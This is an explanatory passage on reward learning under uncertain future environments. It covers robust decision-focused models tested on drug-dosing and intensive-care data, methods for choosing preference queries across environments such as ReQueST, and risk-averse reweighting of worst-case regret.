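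The robust model made much worse predictions than a model fitted for accuracy. Its typical error for drug concentration was 1.70, compared with 0.14 for the accurate model and 3.94 for ordinary decision-focused learning. It overestimated the concentration late in treatment and when the concentration was already high, which made the planner hold back further doses if the reward penalised them. Sharma and colleagues favour simple models partly because clinicians can inspect them, but this one would mislead a clinician who read it as a description of how the drug behaves.

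They also used records of 5,939 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. The training reward covered blood pressure and kidney function, and later rewards gave weight to oxygen levels and consciousness. Ordinary decision-focused learning did much worse as the goals moved away from the training reward. The accurate model was less sensitive to the change but did poorly overall, and the robust model did best across the range. The researchers estimated these results from past records and did not use the models to treat anyone.

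Clinicians only need to give the least and most weight each goal might get, and the method treats all weights in between as equally likely. The researchers' guarantee covers only the goals included in training. The mixture also can't express a goal that nobody listed. If the listed goals are tumour size and drug concentration, no choice of weights represents a patient who mainly wants fewer hospital visits.

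A flexible reward model avoids much of this compromise. If the dynamics are known, a reward model that stores each state's average reward under the current belief leads to the policy with the highest expected return in every environment, so the developer can fit it without knowing the environments. The range of future environments then matters mainly for choosing questions. It also matters for fitting if the reward model is too simple to store the averages, as with the agent that has one number for two directions.

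### Choosing questions for several environments

Lindner and colleagues suggest that future versions of IDRL, their method for choosing questions that distinguish between good policies, could learn rewards for a distribution of environments instead of a single one. The simplest way would be to shortlist policies for each environment, calculate how much each question reduces uncertainty about the differences in their returns, and average the results across environments.

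That average can favour the wrong question. Suppose the apple is again equally likely to be worth 2 or 8, and the wall has a 10% chance of falling. The pear question removes an average variance of 0.1 × 100 = 10, while the apple question removes 9, because the apple matters whether or not the wall falls. This method would therefore select the pear question. But the apple question is worth 0.9 and the pear question only 0.25, because the answer about the pear has value only if the wall falls, when it raises the expected return from 10 to 12.5. Weighting the value of an answer in each environment by that environment's probability avoids the mistake, but it takes more computing.

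A developer can also change the environment used in a question. The wall blocks every route to the pear, so comparing the robot's possible routes can't reveal what the pear is worth. The developer could draw the same map without the wall and ask which route the person would prefer. *CRED* (2026) designs environments for this purpose, because the environment affects how much a comparison reveals.

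*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes a system that stores the environments it encounters after deployment. When it has collected enough, it chooses questions that are informative across the whole batch, updates its belief about the reward and retrains. Nobody has to predict the environments, but the system has already acted in them by the time it asks. The method therefore suits a shopping assistant better than a robot that might break something irreplaceable.

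How well a learned reward performs in tests on new environments also depends on how those environments were chosen. When Mindermann and colleagues tested their flight-buying assistant on new lists of flights, they drew each flight's 20 features at random from the same bell curve as in training. Their good results therefore show only that the assistant could handle new flights like those it was trained on.

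### Questions about behaviour nobody has produced

A system can also ask about imagined behaviour before anyone knows which environment it will face. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built a method called ReQueST that works as follows:

1. Let the system act at random, and train a model of where episodes start and where actions lead.
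2. Use this model to generate imagined behaviour.
3. Ask a person to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Retrain the reward model on the labels, and repeat.

The researchers wanted to choose behaviour by the value of information, but they couldn't compute it because they assumed that the future environment was unknown. Instead, ReQueST generates four kinds of behaviour: behaviour whose reward the model predicts with high uncertainty, behaviour that it scores highly, behaviour that it scores poorly, and behaviour unlike anything in the data. Asking about high-scoring behaviour can reveal overestimates before a policy exploits them.

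In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in the lower left of a map and avoid a trap in the upper right. It started near the goal in training and near the trap in the test. Methods that used feedback only on behaviour in the training environment never learned about the trap, and their agents ran into it 75% of the time and never reached the goal. ReQueST used feedback on positions all over the map. Its reward model identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

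The range of questions depends on what the generator can produce. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment contained only 0 to 4. ReQueST did well, but the researchers had trained its generator on all ten digits. If the food robot's generator had been trained only on trips with the wall up, it might never produce a picture of the robot carrying a pear.

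Reddy and colleagues can loosen this limit by allowing less realistic behaviour. ReQueST maximises

usefulness of the question + λ × log(probability of the behaviour under the generator)

so a smaller λ permits stranger scenes. The navigation task needed strange scenes, because realistic ones would have stayed near the starting corner. In a car-racing game, where the start did not change between training and testing, fully realistic scenes worked best. Programs gave all the labels in these experiments, and a program can label any position on a map. People may not be able to judge a scene that makes no sense.

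Learning from imagined behaviour can still be dangerous, because the random exploration in step 1 can reach unsafe states. A developer can reduce this risk by reusing the generator for many tasks or by training it on recordings of safe behaviour and past accidents.

### Training against the worst regrets

An average over futures gives little weight to rare ones. If the wall has a 10% chance of falling, a robot that hasn't asked about the pear has a 5% chance of fetching a worthless one and losing 8. Its regret averages 0.4 over all futures but 4 over the worst tenth. Asking about the pear removes this regret, so the question looks ten times as valuable to a developer who cares about the worst tenth as to one who cares about the overall average.

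Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*, train prediction models to reduce this kind of regret. In each batch of training examples, their method finds the loss that only the worst tenth exceed, and gives each example the weight

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (loss / threshold − 1)))

With β = 10, an example whose loss is twice the threshold gets a weight of almost 1, and one whose loss is half the threshold gets a weight of less than 0.01. The method then trains as usual with these weights, and it works with existing losses such as SPO+, the convex substitute for regret.

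The researchers tested it on data in which some options were attractive on average but occasionally very bad. For example, some roads had a tenth of their usual cost 80% of the time and three times their usual cost the other 20%. The table gives the average regret in the worst tenth of test cases.

| Task | Squared error | SPO+ | SPO+ with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a route | 5.36 | 11.04 | 4.99 |
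| Packing a bag | 10.73 | 20.54 | 8.18 |
| Choosing investments | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

Ordinary SPO+ had about twice the worst-case regret of squared error on the first two tasks, so training for good decisions on average can make the rare bad ones worse. Reweighting corrected this, and its advantage over squared error was clear in the packing task but smaller than the variation between runs in the route task. On standard data without occasional extremes, reweighting made almost no difference to SPO+.

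People do not always want to minimise their worst regrets. Mandi and colleagues describe a choice between a road that always takes 30 minutes and one that takes 40 minutes on nine days out of ten but only 5 minutes on the tenth, when a tunnel is open. A driver who always takes the 30-minute road has a regret of 25 minutes on the rare day. Taking the other road limits the regret to 10 minutes, so a system that minimises the worst regrets chooses it, even though it takes 36.5 minutes on average. Regret counts a missed opportunity the same way as a harm. A developer who mainly wants to prevent harm could minimise the worst outcomes instead, which would favour the 30-minute road.

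This method takes its range of futures from the training data. The researchers' guarantee assumes that later cases come from the same distribution. The weights can only emphasise cases already in the data, so if the wall is standing in every example, it is also standing in the worst tenth of them.
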